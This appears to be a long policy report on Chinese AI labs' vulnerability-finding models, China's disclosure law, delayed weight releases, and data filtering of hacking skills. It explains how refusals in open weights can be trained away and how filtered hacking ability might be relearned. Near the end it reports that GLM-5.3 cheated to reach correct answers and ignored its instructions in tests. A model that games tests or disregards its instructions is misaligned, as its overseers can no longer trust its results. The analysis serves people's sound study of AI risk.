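360, one of China's biggest security companies, also has a large effort to find software flaws with AI. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported the company's claim that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. The researcher Eugenio Benincasa told SecurityWeek that such claims suggested abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

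Two months later, at a security conference in Beijing, 360 presented two systems, Tulongfeng for finding flaws and Yitianzhen for defence. Unlike GLM-5.3, a general programming model, Tulongfeng combines AI models with 360's own security data and automated tools. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, claimed that it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. He also conceded that the system was 20–30% less capable than American models.

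The 105 confirmed flaws are only 3% of the total. The rest aren't necessarily false, because the government may have been slow to check them. But outsiders have little other evidence for judging Tulongfeng, because no independent tester has verified the claim that it matches Mythos.

Zhou presented the system as a matter of national strength, saying that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). 360 has talked about software flaws in this way for years. In 2017, its chief executive called them "important strategic resources" that should stay in China, according to *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). In 2021, the Chinese government made rules about who must be told of a flaw and when.

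### What the 2021 rules require

The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products in July 2021. The Provisions took effect on 1 September 2021, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the laws in force. "Network products" include hardware and software. The first three articles set out the purpose and scope and divide supervision among the authorities, and the remaining articles contain the duties and penalties.

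| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone | Do not use flaws to endanger networks, unlawfully collect, sell or publish information on them, or knowingly help others who attack |
| 5 | Makers, network operators and platforms that collect flaws | Keep a channel open for reports and keep the logs for at least six months |
| 6 | Anyone who finds a flaw | Encouraged to tell the maker |
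| 7 | Makers | Check and repair the flaw, report it to the industry ministry within two days, and warn affected suppliers and users |
| 8 | Network operators | Check and repair flaws in their own systems at once |
| 9 | Finders and publishers | Follow the limits on publishing and on sending information abroad |
| 10 | Collection platforms and finders | Platforms must register with the industry ministry. Finders are encouraged to report to state databases |
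| 11 | Organisations that find or collect flaws | Prevent leaks |
| 12–15 | Anyone who breaks the rules | Corrections, warnings, fines and other penalties |

The two-day deadline in Article 7 applies to the maker of the product. In *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a guide for clients of the law firm Han Kun, Duan and Xie (2021) write that makers must report flaws to the ministry, while others are only encouraged to. Many foreign accounts miss this difference. Recorded Future, for instance, writes in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* that all discovered flaws must go to the ministry within two days, and the American security expert Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government.

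According to SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, a maker's report must name the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical features, potential harm and scope. The maker doesn't have to include a working exploit, though the technical description could help someone write one. The ministry passes the information to a centre at the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team.

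Article 9 contains the main rules for finders, who may not publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy. If they think the public needs to know earlier, they must assess this jointly with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication. Finders must publish protective measures together with the flaw, must not exaggerate the danger and must not release tools made specifically for attacks. They also need the police ministry's approval to publish during major national events. Even after a repair, they may not publish details of flaws in systems that a network operator is using.

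Article 9 also forbids anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished information about it to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese team may therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but may not share it with an American security firm. Announcement 48 now proposes export limits on flaw-finding tools.

The embargo is therefore a legal duty as well as a courtesy for the Chinese teams behind Z.ai's ledger. Z.ai could not lawfully have disclosed all the flaws in the ledger on the day it released the weights unless the maintainers had remedies ready or the ministries had agreed.

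According to Duan and Xie, makers can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and finders 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refuse to correct a violation or cause serious harm. The provisions take their penalties partly from the Cybersecurity Law, a revised version of which took effect on 1 January 2026, so the amounts may have changed.

### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

Within three months, a difficult case tested the difference between maker and finder. Log4j is free software that many Java programs use to record events. It had a flaw that let attackers take over a computer by getting the program to record a short line of text, such as one typed into a chat box. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

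This followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. But Alibaba Cloud did not promptly tell the industry ministry, which heard about the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, as attack code was spreading publicly. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its platform for sharing threat information for six months.

Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw, but Apache made the software, so Article 10 only encouraged Alibaba Cloud to report it. But Alibaba Cloud also sells software services, some of which very probably include Log4j. Once it knew that its own products contained the flaw, it arguably had two days to report it as their maker. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers also seem to be obliged to report flaws in other companies' code.

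The penalty doesn't settle whether Alibaba Cloud broke Article 7. Suspension from a partnership is not one of the penalties that Duan and Xie list for makers, so the ministry may have punished the company for failing as a partner instead. Whatever the legal basis, Chinese companies could still conclude that staying on good terms with the ministry means reporting serious flaws even when the rules only encourage it.

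### How the rules apply to one invented flaw

Suppose three volunteers in Norway maintain the image library with the false-length flaw, and a Chinese university team runs an open-weight model on it.

On day 1, the model produces a picture that crashes the library. The team spends four days confirming that the crash happens in the newest version and that an ordinary photo app could trigger it. On day 6, the team writes to the Norwegian maintainers, which Article 9 allows because they make the product. The team may also report the flaw to the ministry but doesn't have to. The volunteer maintainers have no business in China, so the two-day deadline does not apply to them.

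The team may not discuss the flaw with a colleague in Singapore or sell it to a foreign company that buys flaws. It is less clear whether the team may warn a foreign Linux distributor that ships the library in its own product but did not write it. The maintainers can avoid the problem by warning the distributor themselves.

On day 8, the team tells a Chinese phone manufacturer about the flaw because its photo app uses the library. The manufacturer now knows of a flaw in its own product, so it must report it to the ministry by day 10. The ministry then informs the police ministry's centre and CNCERT/CC, so several Chinese state bodies know about the flaw while the volunteers are still writing the repair.

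On day 36, the maintainers publish a corrected version and a CVE number. The team can now publish its own account, as long as it includes the fix and leaves out the attack code.

If the maintainers never reply, a team following the usual Western practice, such as Project Zero's, would publish after 90 days, both to put pressure on the maintainers and to let users protect themselves. The Chinese team would still have to seek a joint assessment with the maintainers and leave publication to the two ministries. The flaw could stay secret from the public for a long time, although the state might know about it.

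### Whether the state gets usable flaws first

Critics argue that the rules let Chinese intelligence learn of flaws before anyone can repair them. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021), Katie Moussouris, a specialist in programmes that pay for flaw reports, warned that if Western platforms for such reports had to follow the two-day rule, flaws in foreign companies' products would also reach the ministry.

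Cary and Del Rosso trace how information about a flaw that a company reports to the industry ministry for defensive reasons could reach attackers. CNCERT/CC shares flaws from its database with technical partners, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include Topsec, an army contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security.

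This route gives Chinese intelligence access to the reports, but the evidence that it uses them is weaker. Recorded Future found in 2017, before the current rules, that a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security had apparently delayed publishing serious flaws so that hackers could exploit them. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists, and thought the rules were a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft's assessment was based on less than a year of data.

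They also found that publications in CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems fell from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020 to ten in 2022. Waiting for patches could explain part of the drop, but the delayed flaws should then have appeared later. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry's system said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the missing publications.

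More recent figures are harder to interpret. Recorded Future counted twelve zero-days used by China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025. It suggests the decline from 2023 may mean China is saving its best flaws for a crisis. That is possible, but analysts cited increased use as evidence in 2022. If a decrease also counts as evidence, these figures are a poor test of the theory.

Defenders of the rules have some good points. Schneier noted that the limits on sharing hinder the trade in cyberweapons but still let researchers warn foreign makers. The ministry's database could also help security companies recognise attacks before a patch is ready. Cary and Del Rosso consider this an advantage over the American system, though they could not confirm that security companies can see all the reports. They also note that flaws lose their value quickly. In 2018–2019, makers took about nine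 days to patch a flaw, according to the security firm Mandiant.

The large number of flaws that AI models find weakens this last point. Many of the flaws that Anthropic has reported will stay unpatched for much longer than nine days, and the same is probably true of Z.ai's. An early copy of a report is more useful to an attacker when the repair takes longer.

American practice differs mainly because reporting is voluntary. A researcher can tell the maker, a programme that pays for such reports, or nobody, and no general rule requires all makers to report unpatched flaws to the government. American agencies also find flaws themselves and keep some of them for espionage. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to reveal, and Recorded Future describes that process as generally favouring disclosure. Ruano Rincón points out that the European Union has required manufacturers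 to report flaws since 11 September 2026, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Recorded Future lists two of the companies in this section, 360 and NSFOCUS, among the firms that report flaws directly to the Chinese government. This does not prove that NSFOCUS passed on any of its 205 findings in Z.ai's ledger, and its reports can still help maintainers. But a maintainer who receives one would be wise to assume that Chinese state bodies may already have a copy, and to fix the flaw quickly.

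## Delaying the weights and vetting users

Delaying the release of a finished model's weights can give maintainers some time to repair flaws and give the developer time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In 2026, Z.ai tried a short delay, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship model.

### Delay, vetting and refusal

In a staged release, the developer gives access first to chosen users, then to paying users, and only later publishes the weights. While it hosts the model, it can monitor how people use it and change its plans if it finds something alarming. Once the weights are published, it can't go back to an earlier stage.

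Trusted access gives sensitive functions only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It helps when legitimate and malicious users ask for the same thing. For example, the volunteers who maintain the image library might request a working exploit to test their repair, and a thief might make the same request. A model trained to refuse such requests would refuse both, but a developer that knows who is asking can help the volunteers. Because the developer has to recognise the user at every request, trusted access works only while the sensitive functions run on servers the developer controls.

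A delay differs from a refusal to publish because the developer has committed to releasing the weights. Z.ai set a delay of about two weeks for GLM-5.3. It has said it will release the GLM-5.4 weights after it finishes its safety measures, but has given no date. Alibaba has announced no plan to publish Qwen4-Max. An open-ended delay can become a refusal without an announcement.

### GLM-5.2 in June

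Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after it gave paying subscribers access to the model, which Dataconomy dates to 13 June. That same day Tang Jie, one of the company's founders, posted a statement that The Next Web describes as supporting frontier AI open to all. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted a day later that the weights and model card were not yet available. The weights followed on 16 June under the MIT licence, which the model card describes as "no regional limits, technical access without borders", according to SemiAnalysis.

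The wording was timely because Washington had just ordered a halt to overseas access to top American models, and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the South China Morning Post reported. Foreign customers had seen that they could suddenly lose access to a hosted model, and Z.ai was offering one they could keep. Z.ai's shares rose 32.8% in a day. A long safety delay would have weakened that offer, and the three days between the release of the hosted version and the weights look like an ordinary launch gap. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

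### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August without its weights. It planned to release them two weeks later, after "safety evaluation and hardening", according to baeke.info's summary of the launch post (2026).

Reports differ on who could use the model in the meantime. The Standard reported that a select group of launch partners would get access first and that Z.ai would widen the group later. Axios described a tiered programme that let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the same day that subscribers to Z.ai's GLM Coding Plan could already use the model. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

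The most likely explanation is that subscribers got the model with its safeguards switched on, while partners could also use the functions the safeguards block. Z.ai announced that its most sensitive cybersecurity functions would be open only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. If this is right, the first two stages of the release began on the same day. Anyone who paid $18 could use GLM-5.3 from the start, but only on Z.ai's servers.

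Z.ai told the press that its safeguards were meant to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing. Only one of these safeguards, the model's trained refusals, would be included in the released weights.

While Z.ai delayed releasing the large model's weights, it published those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. Flash has 320 billion parameters. In August, Z.ai confirmed that it was Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that OpenRouter users had been trying out. Flash may be much weaker at hacking, but the published hacking scores are for the large model, so outsiders could not tell from them whether Flash needed a delay too.

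The two weeks ended on 28 August, and Ding and Anderson confirm that GLM-5.3 became open-weight that month. Its licence requires a security review of very large providers. This form of vetting continues after the release, but it covers a few big companies that sell access and does not identify individuals who download the file.

### What Z.ai tested and who decided

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not identify the partners, list what they tried, give the results, or name whoever approved the release.

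The hacking scores on the card are the ones Z.ai announced on 14 August, before the two-week delay began, so readers can't tell whether the "hardening" changed the model. If Z.ai trained it further to refuse attacks, the old scores may no longer describe the file that people download. If Z.ai strengthened only the filters on its own servers, the delay didn't make the downloaded copies any safer. Scores measured on the final weights would have shown whether the model had changed.

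The card also does not mention any function that the hosted model has and the public weights lack. If there is no such difference, people who download the weights get the same exploit-building ability that the vetted scheme was meant to limit, and Z.ai won't know who they are. The Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in one month. It also lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed to use less memory. Downloads overstate the number of users, and a model with 753 billion parameters still needs expensive hardware, but a scheme that vets Z.ai's customers doesn't cover any of these copies.

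A developer can continue trusted access after releasing weights if the public weights belong to a weaker version, as MiniMax plans to do with M4 and its separate Cyber version.

### How new the delay was

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, this was "the first time a Chinese lab is publicly justifying a delayed open release" on safety grounds. He saw it as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

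His claim is about the justification for the delay. Other Chinese developers had already published weights some time after releasing the hosted model, and OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss for safety testing a year earlier. The table shows the delays for several Chinese models from 2026, as of 5 December.

| Model | Hosted version | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
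| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | About 14 days |
| Tencent Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | 16 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | No plan announced | – |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | After safety measures | 12 days so far |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | Hoped for within weeks, after reviews | 2 days so far |

The wait for GLM-5.3's weights was only about three days longer than the wait for Kimi K3's. A delay of this length could be explained without safety concerns, since a developer earns money from hosting a model while nobody else can sell it. Z.ai's publicly stated safety reason still matters because customers and regulators can now ask what the company did during the delay, and can ask the same about its next model. Z.ai and MiniMax have since given safety reasons for holding back GLM-5.4 and M4.

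Critics say that safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download a model, alter it or combine it with other tools, The Standard reported. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page. Brockman has a commercial interest, since OpenAI competes with Z.ai and has its own vetting scheme, but the criticism of Z.ai's scheme doesn't depend on his motives. Z.ai's control over GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

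Z.ai responds that permanent vetting leaves out too many defenders. At the launch, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. Wagner called the plan "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", one that treats openness as an asset. Z.ai's argument is a reasonable case for publishing the weights eventually, but it doesn't explain why two weeks is the right delay.

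### What two weeks can achieve

In two weeks, partners can try to break the safeguards and Z.ai can fix some of the weaknesses they find. Security teams with early access can also use the model to check their own code before attackers can run it unobserved. A full outside assessment probably takes longer. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights came out, even though it could download the model and test it freely.

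The delay was far too short to deal with the flaws that GLM models had already found. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2,383 findings in Z.ai's ledger were still under embargo on 18 August, apparently the same number as at the launch four days earlier. Maintainers and finders would have had to deal with almost 240 a day to clear them by 28 August.

Figures on normal repair times support the same conclusion. Project Zero's 90 days, counted from the launch, would have ended on 12 November, although Z.ai's partners may have reported many of the flaws earlier. The nine-day average that Mandiant measured in 2018–2019 would fit within the interval, but those makers were not receiving thousands of reports. Anthropic's findings are a closer comparison. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported, and 12% of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger would be about 300.

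Some embargoed flaws may already have been patched, since finders often withhold details until users have updated. Even so, a delay of this length gives a head start to a few partners and quick maintainers. A developer that wanted the repairs to come first would have to hold the release until, for example, the ledger showed that maintainers had fixed most of the critical flaws. That could take a year or more where maintainers are slow or absent, and by then rival models could probably find the same flaws.

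*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, proposes that developers release models in tiers and open each one only on credible evidence about its risks, not because of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Z.ai announced the length of the wait before the evaluation was over, so it evidently expected to pass. It could still have postponed the release after a bad result, but it never published what would count as one. GLM-5.4's release is closer to the proposal because it depends on finishing the safety work, though Z.ai again alone decides when that work is done.

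### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and general paid access on 16 November, as Stan reports. These are the first two steps of a staged release, but Alibaba has not promised a third. Developers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

Alibaba does not appear to have publicly explained why it is withholding the weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* quotes a press release in which the company promises only "open-weight, smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series". The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures but gives no reason for the decision. The likely motives are safety, expected regulation and money.

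Safety is the weakest explanation for the decision. Alibaba said it had removed training data aimed at attack skills and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If those measures worked, they made the weights safer to publish. Tencent took similar steps against hacking with Hy4 and then released it. Alibaba has not described Qwen4-Max as too dangerous to release openly, though it may privately doubt its measures.

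Ding and Anderson discuss Alibaba's decision alongside Announcement 48, the draft export rules of 16 October, which could limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. The timing fits, because Alibaba released the weights of its previous flagship in August and withheld this one's a month after the draft. But Moonshot and Tencent both published weights after the draft. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger than Qwen4-Max and scored almost 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Alibaba's own charts, so a rule about world-leading models would threaten Moonshot at least as much. A company that expects a ban might also hurry to publish before it takes effect.

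The commercial explanation has the longest history. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but the contrast holds for only one model in the Max line, Qwen3.8-Max from August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the first Max model with downloadable weights, and the open version handled only text. Earlier, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* had described Alibaba's shift from open to closed models. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max all had closed weights, while anyone could download the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With Qwen4, Alibaba has again closed the flagship and opened a small model of the same size as before, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

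Alibaba planned to charge even for the open Qwen3.8-Max by taking a share of revenue from its biggest commercial users, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). Until then, customers had paid to run Qwen models on Alibaba's cloud but mostly paid nothing to run them in their own data centres. To collect this share, Alibaba would have to find out who is selling its model and how much they earn. With closed weights, every customer has to pay Alibaba or a reseller it has approved.

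Commerce is therefore the best explanation for the closed weights, but the draft export rules may have helped persuade Alibaba to stop opening its flagship after one model. If Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen4-Max once the final rules allow it, regulation will have mattered more than this history suggests.

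## Removing hacking ability before release

A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, even if it delays the release. Before publishing, it can still influence what the model is able to do. In autumn 2026, Moonshot and Tencent both tried data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it well.

### Refusing and being unable

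Suppose someone asks two models for a picture that takes over a computer through the flaw in the image library. The first model can make one but is trained to refuse. The second complies, but its picture only crashes the program. While both models run on their developers' servers, the difference in risk is modest because filters and monitoring back up the first model's refusal.

The difference matters much more once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads the first model can retrain it on examples of requests followed by helpful answers. The examples don't have to contain any hacking, because they only teach the model to comply. To get an exploit from the second model, they would have to teach it to build exploits, which takes suitable material, more computing power and some skill.

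A low test score doesn't show whether a model is unable to hack or just refuses to, unless the testers use a version without refusals. Even a model that fails nine times out of ten is useful to an attacker who can run it a hundred times and check the results automatically.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. It built the model by further training Kimi K3 on tasks from hundreds of fields, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. During this work, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two phases of the training. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming content, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

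The first phase was mid-training, in which a model already trained on a huge amount of general text is then trained on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Hacking material in such a collection might include a researcher's account of how to turn a memory error into an attack. The developer has to find and remove these documents before the model is trained on them.

The second phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program scores the results. The task, its tools and the scoring program make up an environment. In an ordinary programming environment, the model might earn a reward for repairing a faulty program so that it passes the tests. In a vulnerability-research environment, it might earn one for finding an input that crashes a program or takes control of it. A developer that removes vulnerability-research environments takes away practice as well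 as information. The model may still have read about memory errors, but it hasn't learned from thousands of attempts which attacks work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggests that practice matters, since all of its gains in hacking came from further training of an existing base model.

Neither measure removed any hacking knowledge already in K3's weights. K3.1 Pro began with those weights, so the filtering could only limit what the new training added. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still find security flaws, though less well than other advanced models.

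### What the gap between 81.0% and 90.5% shows

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the restrictions. It tested both on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unrestricted version scored 90.5%.

The filtered model had about a tenth fewer successes than the unrestricted version and twice as many failures (19.0% of the test instead of 9.5%). The gap might be wider on harder targets, because the unrestricted version scored so close to the maximum that this test could not register much extra ability.

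Even so, The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor, K3. Either Moonshot's filter missed some hacking material, or general training improved the model's hacking ability as a side effect. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes with commands will also make fewer when it builds an exploit. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, K3.1 Pro's score for running computer commands reliably was 7.9% above the average model's, while K3's had been 4.5% below it.

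K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3, so the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's models but did not reverse it. News reports that say Moonshot "reduced" the model's offensive skills compare the released model with an unreleased version.

Moonshot's benchmark results, which IT之家 reproduces, also allow a comparison with other companies' models:

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unrestricted version | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (October) | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
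|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | 81.0% | 90.5% | 85.7% | 57.1% | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 74.7% | – | – | 54.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 20.7% | – | – | 15.0% | 34.5% | 42.4% |

On Moonshot's own test, the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This fits the company's stated aim of not releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. An attacker who relied on this test would therefore choose DeepSeek's model, which is a fifth the size of K3.1 Pro.

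The comparison with GLM-5.3 is less reassuring. Z.ai had delayed releasing that model's weights for safety reasons. About ten weeks after they came out, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scored 20 points higher on ExploitBench even though Moonshot had deliberately weakened it. GLM-5.3's score of 15.0% on ExploitGym matches Z.ai's report that the model solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit. If Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro under the same conditions, that model solved about 180.

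Moonshot published the weights by 4 November, as it had promised. Metro Libre dates the release to that day, while TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported it on the 5th, which may be due to time zones.

Nobody outside Moonshot appears to have repeated the comparison by early December. Outsiders would need the internal test and the unrestricted version as well as the public weights, and publishing the unrestricted version would defeat the purpose of the filtering. Moonshot could let a testing body run both versions in private. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by the British and American governments in July, covers only K3.

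It is also hard to say how much the filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming ability, because measuring that fairly would also require the unrestricted version's coding scores. K3.1 Pro is strong at programming, and Agent Arena ranks it first among open-weight models for coding.

### What Tencent did to Hy4

Tencent tried to separate defensive from offensive skills. It said in its press release that it had trained Hy4 on defensive security data and prioritized proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Reuters reported that the training covered finding flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems, testing them for weaknesses, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

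In the case of the image library, Hy4 should be able to notice that the code never checks the length in the file header, and to write the missing check. It should be worse at making a picture that takes over a computer. These tasks are hard to separate because the model has to make a picture that crashes the program to prove that the flaw is real, and an attacker would start with the same picture. Tencent's filter can make the remaining steps harder, but a skilled attacker may be able to do those without the model.

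Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 before its launch and found no sign that it posed "higher risks" in helping people break into software or get around security protections. That finding depends on what they compared it with, because a model that is no riskier than dangerous rivals can still be dangerous. Tencent also tested for biological risks and concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful experiments meaningfully easier.

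Tencent (2026) promised a system card at the launch and released one with the weights. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), the card describes the test methods, the results and the known risks. This goes further than Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3, which had no results from its safety evaluation.

Tencent also released Hy4's base model, the version produced by the first long phase of training on text. Developers normally train models to refuse requests later, so a base model usually has few or no refusals to remove. It is also a convenient starting point for anyone who wants to train the model differently. Filtering the text for that first phase would reduce the base model's hacking ability too, but if Tencent filtered only the later phases, the base model still has whatever it picked up about hacking from general text. Outsiders can now test this by giving the base model the same security problems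 as the finished one.

### How well filtering survives further training

Data filtering helps an open-weight model only if the missing ability is hard to put back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They filtered the data by searching for suspicious terms, then having a small language model judge the documents that contained them. The models trained on filtered data knew far less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

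The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training substantially. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add to a finished model had mostly failed after a few dozen steps. In the researchers' own comparison, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as such safeguards. One clear weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

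Moonshot's filtering is probably less durable. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and nobody knows whether the result holds at that size. More importantly, *Deep Ignorance* removed the hazardous text before training began, while Moonshot started with a model that was already good at hacking. The unrestricted version, trained with the hacking material left in, reaches 90.5%, and someone who downloads K3.1 Pro and adds similar material might recover much of the difference. No one seems to have published such an attempt.

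Cost would stop many people from trying to restore the ability. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed one, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. A lone criminal would struggle to pay for the hardware, but a government or a well-funded criminal group would not. If one of them restored the ability and uploaded the result, everyone else could download it.

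*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that data filtering fails against adversaries who control an open-weight model or develop their own offensive tools. Filtering cannot stop adversaries who develop their own tools. For those who control the model, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that "fails" is too strong in biology, where filtering made the adversary's work much harder, but the claim is more plausible in hacking.

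### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

A programming assistant does not need the fairly specialised knowledge used to make a biological virus more dangerous, but hacking knowledge cannot be separated from programming knowledge in the same way. To write a safe program for opening images, a model has to know that the length in a file's header may be false and that writing past the end of a block of memory can corrupt other data. Attackers use the same two facts, but a filter that removed them would leave a model that writes unsafe code.

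Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* attributes the success of Anthropic's Mythos to a combination of computing power, large amounts of software-related data, tools built for finding flaws, speed and some autonomy. Filtering affects only part of the data, and an attacker can supply the tools and computing power separately.

Hacking is also easier for a model to relearn than biology. A computer can report within seconds whether an input crashed a program, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can set up practice tasks and let the model learn by trial and error, without the documents that the developer removed. In biology, missing text is much harder to replace because someone has to carry out an experiment to learn whether a method works, which takes time, materials and a laboratory.

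The weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found also matters more for hacking, because the most important information is the code of the program under attack, which an attacker normally gives the model anyway. If the model can search the web, it can also read public descriptions of similar flaws.

Moonshot's result is consistent with this, since K3.1 Pro still passed 81.0% of a hacking test after the filtering. But Moonshot filtered only the later training, so the result doesn't prove that the subject itself limits the method. To find out how much it does, a developer would have to filter hacking material from the start of training and test the resulting model.

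Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot eliminate the risk. That seems a fair judgement of the filtering so far. Much stricter filtering would also make the model less useful to defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain the image library, who need a model that can recognise a missing length check.

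## What outside tests of Chinese open-weight models found

Between July and October 2026, governments and companies outside China tested several Chinese open-weight models, mostly on hacking. These tests separately measure three things that news reports often merge. An ability test measures what the model can do, such as whether it can turn the false-length flaw in the image library into a working exploit. A safeguard test measures whether it refuses when a thief asks for that exploit. A conduct test measures whether it keeps to its instructions when working for an honest user, such as a maintainer who allows it to attack only a test copy of the library.

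A model can do well on one test and badly on another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests run by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 broke into networks in simulated attacks. The cheating mentioned in the title happened in separate exercises, where the model ignored its instructions.

### What the models can do

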